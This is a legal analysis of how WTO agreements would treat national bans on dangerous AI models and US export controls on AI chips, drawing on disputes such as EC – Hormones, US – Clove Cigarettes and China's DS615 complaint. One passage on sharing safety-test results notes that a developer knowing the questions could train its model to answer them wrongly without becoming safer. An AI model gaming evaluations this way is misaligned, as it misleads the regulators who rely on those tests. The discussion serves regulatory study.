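These findings should help a state that regulates AI. It could aim to prevent all AI-assisted chemical attacks, and a complainant could not argue that a few would be tolerable. It could also rely on serious researchers even if many of their colleagues disagreed. But the state would not have the kind of evidence France had. Doctors had studied the deaths of asbestos workers for decades, while the evidence that a new model could help to cause a catastrophe comes mainly from tests carried out before any such harm, so the state would have to explain why a high score on those tests indicates real danger.

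Two other disputes arose under the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. It is stricter than the TBT Agreement because it requires states to base their measures on a scientific risk assessment.

In *EC – Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU had studies showing a general link between the hormones and cancer, but they did not examine the risk from residues in meat. One expert had estimated that such residues might cause cancer in about one woman in a million, but he had not studied the question specifically. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that this evidence was not enough, and that the precautionary principle could not replace the risk assessment that the agreement required. It agreed that a state may consider how people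 behave in practice, including whether farmers might misuse the hormones, but found that the EU had not properly assessed that risk.

The duty to carry out a risk assessment does not apply to AI models, because they are not food and the TBT Agreement has no such duty. The reasoning about specific evidence probably does apply. A report arguing that AI might someday help terrorists resembles the EU's general studies on cancer. A test comparing how well novices can plan the steps of making a toxin with and without a particular model is much closer to a study of residues in meat. The finding on misuse is also useful to regulators, because many of the worst fears about frontier AI depend on what someone might do with it.

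The SPS Agreement also lets a state act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The TBT Agreement has no matching clause. A state could still write a review date and a research plan into its AI ban, which would make it harder to argue that the ban restricted trade more than necessary.

The other dispute, *EC – Biotech*, was about delay. Between 1999 and 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained. In 2006 a panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It did not decide whether the products were safe. The EU said it was being cautious while the science developed. The panel thought a cautious regulator could refuse an application or attach conditions to an approval, but still had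 to decide.

The panel also ruled against bans by six European countries. Their governments could not claim that the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products. The dispute was still on the WTO's agenda in February 2026, when the EU delivered another status report, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026).

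This ruling seems the most relevant to a state that requires safety tests, since Article 5 of the TBT Agreement also requires regulators to assess products quickly. If a regulator has six people who can evaluate a frontier model, and foreign developers wait a year for a slot, the regulator might breach the agreement without refusing anyone. A year is also longer than many models stay on the market. The ruling on the six national bans suggests that if a minister bans a model that the country's AI safety institute has passed, the minister will need evidence that the institute did not have, or a good reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

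### US-Clove Cigarettes: a good aim and an uneven ban

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young people, including clove, but exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes had 0.1% of the American market. A quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, which were mostly made in American factories, according to ASIL's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*. Indonesia, which supplied most of the clove cigarettes, complained about the ban.

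The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act’s Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains that the WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claim under Article 2.2 because Indonesia had not proved that the US ban on clove cigarettes was more restrictive than necessary. The panel agreed with Indonesia under Article 2.1 because the ban was discriminatory.

On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body first considered whether clove and menthol cigarettes were "like" products. As with services, this depends on whether they compete, and the Appellate Body held that competition in part of the market is enough. Young people saw clove and menthol cigarettes as similar ways to start smoking, so the products were "like" even if many adult smokers would never swap one for the other.

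The law clearly hurt the imported product, so the remaining question was whether the harm came only from a "legitimate regulatory distinction". The United States said that a menthol ban could leave millions of addicted smokers needing treatment and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not convinced, because the addiction is to nicotine and smokers could have switched to ordinary cigarettes. Menthol, like clove, also masks the harshness of tobacco, which was the reason for banning clove. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, argues that scepticism about this distinction probably decided the outcome.

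In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body found that the danger of asbestos could make it unlike safer fibres, partly because the danger affects what people are willing to buy. But an AI model's hidden ability to help with a weapon may not affect buyers at all. A company choosing between two coding assistants compares price and quality, and might not know that one of them can also design a pathogen. A panel would then probably treat the models as like products, and the state would have to show that it distinguished between them based on danger and applied that distinction even-handedly.

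The United States also lost on timing. States must normally leave at least six months between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it, except when urgent problems of safety, health or national security arise. According to Third World Network, the panel found that the United States had left less than six months.

### Is there an international standard for AI safety?

If a relevant international standard exists, the state should normally use it. If the state's rule follows the standard and pursues one of the aims that Article 2.2 lists, a panel will presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a standard-setting body must be open to all WTO members. The standard in that case did not qualify because new countries needed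 an invitation to join the agreement that established it. An evaluation method written by a group of governments that admits new members only by invitation, or by the leading AI companies, would probably not qualify for the same reason.

The obvious candidates are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more. They cover topics such as terminology, risk management and bias. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify compliance. A developer could hold that certificate and still sell a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. None of the committee's published standards seems to specify which capabilities are too dangerous to sell, or how to test for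 them. Azevedo adds that many AI standards are guidelines that leave governments much discretion, so it may be hard to tell whether a law is "in accordance" with them.

European bodies are writing standards for the AI Act, but those are regional. Guidelines from an international organisation may not count as international standards either, because a panel refused to treat the World Health Organization's guidelines as a standard in the dispute over Australian tobacco packaging.

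For now, a state that writes its own dangerous-capability test probably does not breach Article 2.4. But it gets no presumption in its favour, and it must notify its draft if the effect on trade may be significant. In a 2002 dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines in the EU, the Appellate Body held that Article 2.4 applies to laws already in force when the dispute arises. If ISO published a test for biological risk next year, older national tests would therefore have to take account of it. The complainant would still have to prove that ISO's test was effective and appropriate for the state's aim, which would be difficult if the state wanted more protection than the test provided.

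### A worked example: one model fails, its rival is untested

Suppose South Korea made it illegal to sell a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a chemical weapon. An American company sells its model there both online and on servers that hospitals and banks install in their own buildings. A Korean company sells similar servers with its own model. The regulator tests the American model, which fails, and orders the company to withdraw it. Nobody has tested the Korean model, and the United States complains.

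The TBT Agreement probably applies to the server, because the law prohibits a product feature, as the French decree did, and the evaluation is a conformity assessment procedure. South Korea might argue that the withdrawal order covers a single product and sets no product characteristic, but the United States could challenge the law together with the way the regulator applies it.

Discrimination would be South Korea's biggest problem. The two servers are probably like products because hospitals choose between them, and the order removes the American one while leaving its Korean competitor free to take its customers. South Korea would argue that it distinguishes between models that failed and models that did not, but the Korean model has not been tested and may well have the same dangerous capability. Whether a model has been tested does not show how dangerous it is, so a panel would probably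 find this distinction even weaker than the one between clove and menthol cigarettes.

South Korea would have a stronger case if it had published a sensible order for testing, such as starting with the models that score highest on general chemistry tests, and the Korean model was due to be tested the following month. If that model then passed, the difference in treatment would reflect a difference in danger. If it failed and the regulator withdrew it too, the discrimination would end. South Korea would probably lose if it delayed the test for a year without explanation. The United States could also complain if the regulator had left French or Chinese models untested, because Article 2.1 includes most-favoured-nation treatment.

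South Korea would have a stronger case on necessity. Preventing chemical attacks is a legitimate aim. The United States might propose that the company add a filter to block dangerous questions, or sell only to customers whose identity it has checked. South Korea could reply that a hospital employee with access to the server might remove the filter, and that its chosen level of protection rules out that risk. The asbestos ruling supports this reply. The United States would do better to argue that the withdrawal achieves little while an equally capable Korean model is on sale. South Korea would also have to readmit the American model if the company fixed the problem, since Article 2.3 forbids a state from keeping a technical regulation when a less restrictive one would deal with changed circumstances.

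South Korea should have notified the law as a draft, while it could still amend the text. In an emergency, it could skip this step, but would have to notify the law immediately afterwards and explain the urgency. A test result from last week might qualify as an emergency, but a general worry about AI that the government has had for years would be less convincing.

Sharing the test results could cause a further dispute. Article 5 requires the regulator to give the company its results in a "precise and complete manner" so that the company can correct the fault. The regulator may want to withhold some of them, because a full account would contain instructions for making the weapon, and a developer who knew the questions could train its model to answer them wrongly without making it any safer. The agreement was written for products that cannot be trained on the test questions. South Korea might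 offer a summary and a retest with new questions, but no panel has decided whether that would satisfy Article 5.

The online version falls under GATS. If South Korea has opened the relevant services sector, the United States could claim a breach of national treatment on the same facts. South Korea would then have to rely on the general exceptions and explain why the Korean model was still for sale.

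## Do export controls on AI chips and models break trade rules?

Export controls restrict what foreign customers can buy from a country, while licences, tests and bans restrict what foreign companies can sell there. Two GATT articles limit a state's use of export controls.

GATT Article XI bars states from prohibiting or restricting exports to other WTO members, whether through quotas, "export licences or other measures". It doesn't cover duties, taxes and other charges, so the article lets a state tax chip exports but not block them. The article has a few exceptions of its own, such as temporary limits to relieve a critical shortage of food or another essential product, but none for security.

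The most-favoured-nation duty in GATT Article I covers exports as well as imports. If a state lets chips go to Japan without a licence, it must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like chips going to any other member. The duty also covers charges, so a tax on chip exports to only one country would breach Article I even though it would satisfy Article XI.

A licensing requirement restricts trade if officials can refuse the licence, but hardly does if they grant it automatically. In 1999 a panel held that India's import licences were restrictions under Article XI because they were discretionary, and the article treats exports in the same way. A state can also breach the article by delaying licences, even if it refuses none. The 1988 panel on Japanese semiconductors found that informal pressure on chipmakers restricted exports, and it also objected to Japan's export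 licences because they took up to three months to arrive.

### How the American chip controls changed

The American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security started requiring licences to export the most advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment to China. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American software or machines. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), every high-end chip in the world had some such connection to the United States. Weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in these technologies. In November 2022, China's imports of chip-making equipment were down 40%.

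The bureau tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The December changes extended them to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on and to more equipment made outside the United States (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, while 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused licences. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years before it needed licences, and could double that limit by agreeing to align its export controls with American ones. Companies had until 15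 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule.

The tiers would have been hard to defend under either article. The middle tier had a quota that could be doubled in return for cooperation, but Article I requires unconditional treatment. India, Poland and Switzerland were in that tier and could have complained, but had little reason to once the administration dropped the rule.

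The next change loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips case by case, rather than presuming refusal. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they are exported.

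According to Völkerrechtsblog, these sales also carry a 25% tariff on chips made abroad. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the testing condition brings them through the United States. The government can charge duty when they enter, but the US Constitution forbids it from taxing exports. Article XI of GATT would allow an export tax, but in the 1990s the United States promised other WTO members that it would charge no duty on imported semiconductors. The tariff probably breaks that promise unless an exception applies, and Taiwan would be the obvious complainant.

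The latest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It formally repeals the three tiers, which it notes have "never been enforced". Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (the bureau's measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 H200 chips. Officials decide case by case, and the requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

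An older requirement already covered direct sales of chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, such as a subsidiary in Germany. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that this requirement predates the three-tier rule and survived its suspension. The January policy on the H200 also appears to still apply.

The November rule raises a clear problem under Article I because it requires licences to export chips to Malaysia and four other countries, while the same chips can go to Japan without one. The bureau says the five present a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. Under the TBT Agreement, a state can defend an uneven rule by showing that it rests on a legitimate distinction, but the Appellate Body held in the 2014 seal products dispute that this defence is not available under Article I. The United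 States could therefore rely on the diversion risk only under an exception.

The exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States is harder to attack under Article I, because it favours American companies rather than those of another foreign country. Malaysia could still cite the exemption to question whether the rule is only about security.

### China's complaint: DS615

On 12 December 2022 China asked the United States for consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO dispute. The case, DS615, covers the October 2022 rule, the American export control statute and regulations, and the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that the United States considers a security concern. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) sets out China's seven claims.

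| Provision | What China claims |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I | Products for China face rules that like products for other members do not |
| GATT Article XI | The controls restrict exports to China |
| GATT Article X:1 | The United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the new requirements |
| GATT Article X:3 | The United States does not administer the controls in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way |
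| Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, Article 2 | The controls are also investment measures that conflict with Article XI |
| TRIPS Article 28 | The controls stop patent owners from selling or licensing their patents |
| GATS Article VI | The United States unreasonably administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, and offers no prompt and proper review |

China can challenge the US export controls without showing that they blocked a particular sale, because WTO law presumes that a breach harms other members and allows complaints against a rule as written. China also argued in advance that the security exception did not apply, because the United States was using it to preserve its technological lead.

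China revised its request in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. In the last addition, made after the American rules of December 2024, China complained that the United States presumed approval for export licences to other countries, and that the licence requirement applied to Chinese companies abroad.

The United States agreed to consult, but in its reply of 12 January 2023 it called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. It gave nearly the same answer to the revised request. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. According to the American letter published by USTR, the United States refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine, and accepted Taiwan, which had pointed to its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue.

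Almost four years later, the case still appears to be at the consultation stage. The United States could not have kept it there alone, because the complaining state can ask for a panel if consultations do not settle the dispute within 60 days, and the defending state can block only the first request. China seems never to have requested a panel, but it still could, because a request for consultations does not expire.

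One likely reason is that China would gain little from winning. Within days of the complaint, National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out that the United States could appeal any ruling to an Appellate Body that cannot hear appeals. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported that in September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time.

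China may also want to avoid the precedent, because it restricts exports itself. In December 2024 it responded to the chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2026 it announced that exporters would have to register before shipping 40 more kinds of product, including some related to AI, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

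Bargaining has also worked faster than litigation. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Within weeks it agreed to suspend that rule for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals.

### Is the breach a close call?

Most writers assume that security controls breach Article XI and go straight to the security exception, but Jaffe calls it a "close call" whether the American controls breach Articles I and XI at all. Jaffe accepts that the wording of both articles seems to forbid the controls, but finds reasons for doubt in past practice. No tribunal has ever applied either article to a security control, and Western governments coordinated such controls throughout the Cold War with hardly any complaints, which in Jaffe's view gives them a presumption of legitimacy.

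The main exception was a 1949 complaint by Czechoslovakia that the United States required export licences for some destinations and not for others. Member governments then decided disputes by vote. They rejected the complaint 17 to 1, and their chairman told them not to consider whether the licences conformed to Article I. Cuba's delegate said the question needed no answer because the security exception overrode that article. Jaffe treats the episode as early support for a very strong security exception, which seems right. But the episode is poor evidence that the licences did not breach Article I, since a state that has broken no rule does not need an exception. The vote also took place at the start of the Cold War and came with almost no legal reasoning.

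Jaffe suggests that the United States could read "export licences" in Article XI to mean only licences that share out a quota, and finds some support in the Japanese semiconductor case. But in that case Japan pressed its chipmakers over prices and set no quota, and the panel read Article XI as covering every kind of restriction except duties and charges. The argument has become weaker still since January 2026, because the United States now caps chip sales to China at half of American sales, which is a quota.

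Jaffe also draws conclusions from what other complainants left out. When the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's restrictions on rare earths, they did not invoke Article I, and they contested China's conditions for becoming an exporter under the terms on which it joined the WTO rather than under Article XI. Both choices have simpler explanations. China's quotas limited exports to every country, so no destination was favoured, and when China joined the WTO it made an explicit promise about who could export.

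South Korea invoked both articles in a complaint about export controls based on destination. In 2019 Japan stopped allowing "bulk" licences, which cover many shipments, for three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and screens, so exporters had to apply for each contract separately. Japan set no quota, so Korea evidently thought that Article XI could apply without one. The WTO agreed to set up a panel in 2020, but no panel heard the case, and Korea withdrew the complaint in March 2023 as relations improved. By then, according to research that Jaffe cites, the controls had sharply reduced trade in the chemicals between the two countries, and both had traded more with the United States.

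The best support for the American side comes from the 2011 panel report in *China – Raw Materials*. The panel considered licences that only carry out a restriction justified by another GATT provision, such as the security exception. It thought these licences comply with Article XI as long as they add no restriction of their own, for example by giving officials undefined discretion to refuse. On this view, a panel could not find a breach in DS615 until it had decided whether the security exception applied. But in 2012 the Appellate Body set aside the panel's findings on licensing because the complaints had not linked each measure clearly enough to a rule. The reasoning now has little formal weight, though it may still persuade a later panel. Even then, the American system might not meet the panel's condition, because it leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

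Jaffe acknowledges the strongest evidence that Article XI covers security licences. In 2012, WTO members decided that each member must notify "all quantitative restrictions in force", including those on exports, and name the WTO rule that justifies each one. The WTO's guide to the article lists the security exception among the possible justifications. Members would not need to justify security licences if Article XI did not cover them.

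A panel therefore seems likely to find that the American controls breach Articles I and XI. The outcome would then depend on the security exception, as Jaffe also expects.

### Keeping chips for domestic buyers

A government may also limit exports for reasons that have little to do with security, such as making sure its own AI companies get enough chips. China has twice lost WTO cases over policies of this kind.

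In *China – Raw Materials*, the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged China's limits on exports of materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc. The limits made these materials easier for Chinese factories to buy than for foreign ones. For some of the materials, China relied on GATT's general exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, but the panel found that China had not also restricted production or consumption at home, as the exception requires. China also argued that its quota on one type of bauxite relieved a critical shortage. The quota had been in place for at least ten years with no sign that it would end, and in 2012 the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that it was not temporary.

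China produced more than nine-tenths of the world's rare earths when its export quotas were challenged in *China – Rare Earths*. In defence of the quotas, it could at least point to domestic limits on mining. The panel found that the quotas served industrial policy by keeping supplies for Chinese manufacturers, and that the domestic limits did not place a comparable burden on those manufacturers. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August 2014, and China ended the quotas a few months later.

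The January 2026 rule similarly requires that no American customer wait because of a sale to China. The bureau links this requirement to national security. If the United States instead defended it as a response to a shortage of AI chips, it would have to show that the shortage was critical and the limit temporary, but the rule has no end date.

The two cases also matter for a state that restricts chip exports in the name of AI safety. It might argue that fewer chips abroad mean fewer dangerous training runs. Chips are not a natural resource, so the conservation exception would not apply, and the state would probably rely on the exception for protecting life. A complainant would then ask whether the state also limits how many chips its own developers can buy. If it doesn't, the policy would look a lot like China's conservation quotas. The state would have a much better defence if it also required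 its own developers to get a licence for large training runs.

### Foreign-made chips, rented computers and model weights

Some of the American controls may fall outside Article XI. The United States claims the right to stop a factory in Taiwan from selling a chip to a Chinese customer if the chip was made with American equipment, even if it never enters American territory. China could argue that Article XI covers this sale, because it protects exports of "any product" to another member and does not require the product to leave from the state that restricts it. The United States could answer that a state's obligations on exports concern only its own exports. No tribunal seems to have decided the question, and Jaffe leaves it for further research.

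The remote-access rule is partly a control on goods. When an exporter needs a licence to ship chips to a Malaysian data centre, GATT applies to the shipment, even if the reason for the licence is who will rent the chips. But the rule also covers a data centre that already has its chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer. The owner then needs a licence, but GATT does not apply because only a service crosses a border.

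GATS would give China little help there. It has no general ban on restricting exports. Its market access and national treatment duties protect foreign suppliers who want to sell in a member's market, and its most-favoured-nation duty also protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers. So an American law that barred Amazon or Microsoft from renting compute to Chinese companies would probably breach none of these three duties. China's complaint in DS615 fits this reading, because its only GATS claim is about how the United States administers one part of its rules.

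Malaysia might have a better GATS claim than China, because its cloud companies need a licence to receive advanced chips and their Japanese competitors do not. That difference could breach the most-favoured-nation duty. The United States would probably reply that the licensing rule concerns chips, and that GATS does not make it responsible for services that Malaysian companies sell to third countries. Neither argument has come before a WTO panel.

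Whether export controls on model weights break trade rules may depend on how the weights are sent. A licence requirement for weights on a hard drive would probably fall under Article XI. If weights sent over the internet count as a service, a state could forbid its developers to send them abroad while breaching almost no trade rules. The three-tier American rule of January 2025 included a control on the weights of closed models (those that developers do not publish). According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that category from the control list, so WTO members now have no American rule on weights to challenge.

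The controls that the United States placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show why it could matter whether a model is a product or a service. Most foreign customers used the models online, so they lost a service when Anthropic switched the models off. A government that wanted to complain on their behalf would first have had to persuade a panel that access to a model is a product, because GATS protects suppliers and the supplier was American. Chips are products, so a government that cuts off another country's supply of them has to rely on an exception, which for the American controls is the security exception.

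## When does national security excuse a breach of trade law?

The security exception in GATT Article XXI has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets a state act to meet its obligations under the UN Charter, such as carrying out Security Council sanctions. Most of the debate concerns paragraph (b), which allows any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as long as the action fits one of three clauses. The exceptions in GATS and TRIPS are close copies. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints the three texts together.

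| Clause of Article XXI(b) | What it covers in GATT and TRIPS | What differs in GATS Article XIV *bis* |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Action relating to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium | Adds fusionable materials |
| (ii) | Action relating to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment | Covers only services that supply a military establishment |
| (iii) | Action taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations | Nothing |

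The difference in clause (ii) could matter for AI because GATS has no clause for weapons as such. A state might regard an online model that breaks into computer networks as a weapon, but it would have to show that the service supplies an army, which it could not do if the customers were criminals.

Article XXI has no opening clause like the one under which the American gambling laws failed. A state that qualifies may treat a rival worse than an ally, and it need not show that no milder measure was available. This makes the exception attractive to governments that restrict chip exports by destination.

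### Which words leave the judgment to the state?

The phrase "which it considers" clearly gives the state some discretion. The dispute is about how much of paragraph (b) the phrase governs. In the first case under the article, Russia argued that it governs the whole paragraph, so a state only has to invoke the exception. The EU, which took part as a third party, argued that it governs only the word "necessary", and that a panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency as it would check any other fact.

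WTO panels have mostly agreed with the EU. The state decides what is necessary and, within limits, what its essential security interests are, but the panel decides whether one of the three clauses applies.

The duty to apply treaties in good faith limits how a state can use the security exception. A state must describe its security interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and it may not relabel a commercial interest as a security one. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting that interest. This is much easier to meet than the "necessary" test in the general exceptions.

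### What counts as an emergency in international relations?

Ukraine brought the first case, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. From January 2016, Russia let Ukrainian goods cross its territory to Kazakhstan by road and rail only if they entered from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. It banned some goods from crossing. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a state had invoked security, and it did not try to show that these rules complied with GATT.

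In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but ruled for Russia. The WTO's *Russia* (2019) defines an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not count unless they give rise to defence or public order interests. Relations between Russia and Ukraine qualified because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

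Russia had said very little about the threat. It gave the panel a hypothetical scenario and pointed to a published WTO review of Ukraine's trade policy. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the danger was obvious, but said a state has to explain more the further its emergency is from armed conflict.

*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* applied the same test under TRIPS. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting sports that the Qatari company beIN held the rights to. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted the pirates.

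In 2020 the panel found that the break in relations was an emergency. It excused the measure keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company, accepting that this could plausibly protect Saudi security as part of ending all contact with Qatar. It did not excuse letting the pirates go unpunished, because it saw no connection between that and security, especially as the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. A panel could divide an AI rule in the same way and excuse only the parts related to security.

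The third dispute was about the duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States imposed on most countries in March 2018, on the ground that imports were weakening industries its defence relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and the United States pointed to the world's excess capacity for making steel. In December 2022 the panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that excess capacity did not meet that standard. In *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, Alexander (2023) says these rulings mainly ended the idea that a state can invoke the exception whenever it likes.

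Twelve days later another panel decided *US – Origin Marking*. In 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States had required goods made there to be labelled "China". It argued that the loss of Hong Kong's autonomy threatened its own essential security. The panel read "emergency" as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and found none. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) reports that the panel noted that the United States had left most of its dealings with Hong Kong unchanged, and that no member had cut diplomatic or economic ties with Hong Kong or China. The panel did accept that an emergency can involve more than two members.

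Chaisse and Olaoye conclude that better evidence would "probably not" have saved the American case. Kim, in *Chip Security*, goes further and reads the rulings as limiting this part of the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That seems slightly too strict. A near-breakdown in relations was enough for the Hong Kong panel, and if a panel read the phrase "heightened tension or crisis" from the Russian case on its own, it could describe relations between the United States and China for much of the past decade.

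A future panel would have some room to choose between these readings, because WTO members adopted only the report in the Russian case. The losing governments appealed the others to an Appellate Body that could not hear them, which left those reports without formal legal force. Still, panels have followed one another closely on this article, and none has accepted that an emergency existed without an armed conflict or a break in relations.

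### Why the United States says panels may not decide

The United States lost all five of its cases and accepts none of the rulings. It argued in the steel dispute that members never agreed to legal review of their security measures when they joined the WTO (USTR, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, 2021). It reads the text as letting each state decide whether there is an emergency.

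The wording of Article XXI weighs against the view that a state can decide everything for itself. If it could, the article's three clauses would serve no purpose, as Ukraine pointed out in its case against Russia. Some later agreements leave such clauses out. The security exceptions in the CPTPP and in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protect measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security, and list no circumstances. The United States cites such agreements as evidence of a shared understanding that the state decides, but they could just as well show that Article XXI means something different. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) also examines how GATT members used the article from 1949 onwards, and finds that their practice does not leave its use entirely to the state.

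The practical objections are better. The American ambassador to the WTO, Maria Pagan, told members in January 2023 that the rulings seemed to forbid a state to protect itself "until after irreparable damage is done", which would leave no room for deterrence or preparation. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, she also said that the WTO has no competence to assess its members' foreign relations. A panel of three trade specialists is indeed an odd body to decide how close two nuclear powers are to a breakdown in relations. But if panels could not review the question at all, they would have to accept any tariff that a government called a security measure.

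In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed that WTO members overturn the rulings by adopting a binding interpretation of the security exceptions in GATT, GATS and TRIPS. Under the proposal, set out in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. The paper also argues that litigation is futile because no ruling will change a government's view of its own security.

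The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but under that proposal a state harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint. Such a complaint concerns a measure that takes away a benefit the complainant could reasonably have expected, even if the measure breaks no rule. If the complaint succeeds, the defendant may keep the measure but should offer compensation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) points out that the new text does not mention this remedy, and asks whether it is still available. The remedy might not help a country cut off from chips much, because the few complaints of this kind that succeeded were about states that undercut their own tariff promises, and the country would have to show that it was entitled to expect more chips.

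Other governments have given the American idea little support. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, compares the papers that members submitted on WTO reform. China and the African Group complained that states were abusing the security exceptions, and wanted the WTO to police them more strictly. The United Kingdom asked for a solution that satisfies everyone. (China has not always been so firm. As a third party in the Russian case, it accepted that the panel could review the measures, but urged "extreme caution".)

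An interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members (125 of 166), and in practice the WTO almost always waits for consensus. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, for which the United States had prepared its paper, ended in March 2026 without meaningful reform, according to Lokmat Times' *WTO reform stalls, US pushes own trade path* (2026). For now, a panel would probably still review an AI case.

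### Clause (ii): goods for a foreign army

A state can invoke clause (ii) without an emergency. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) argues that the clause is therefore the proper test for export controls in peacetime. None of the rulings described above settled what the clause means.

The first half of the clause covers "arms, ammunition and implements of war", which Svetlicinii and Su take to mean things intended for combat. They think the text leaves open whether this includes a chip designed to guide a missile. The second half covers other goods when the trade in them is "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". General-purpose AI chips could only come under this second half.

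The word "indirectly" dates from 1947, when the Australian delegate to the GATT negotiations asked about iron ore that ordinary smelters would buy first but that would end up with a foreign army. The American delegate replied that a state could stop the export if it was satisfied that the purpose was to supply the military, "immediately or ultimately". Australia also wanted to protect measures that a state needed for its long-term security plans. The American delegate objected that a state could "restrict almost anything in the world on that ground", and the negotiators left such wording out. The omission counts against a government that defends chip controls as a way to keep a long-term lead in technology.

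Svetlicinii and Su draw a "purpose test" from this history. The state must show that the trade is meant to supply a military establishment, and that it had reason to believe so when it acted. Showing that an army could use the goods is not enough. Svetlicinii and Su would apply the test in two steps. Before putting a product on a control list, a state would need evidence that the product has a military use, and before refusing a particular licence, it would need evidence about that shipment or customer.

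The second step is difficult for chips. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences in 1949, the United States described an order for ball bearings that the buyer said were for farm machinery. American experts concluded from the bearings' size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. Examining an Nvidia H200 would not reveal its intended use in this way, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks military targets. The evidence has to come from the customer, and armies do not usually disclose what they buy.

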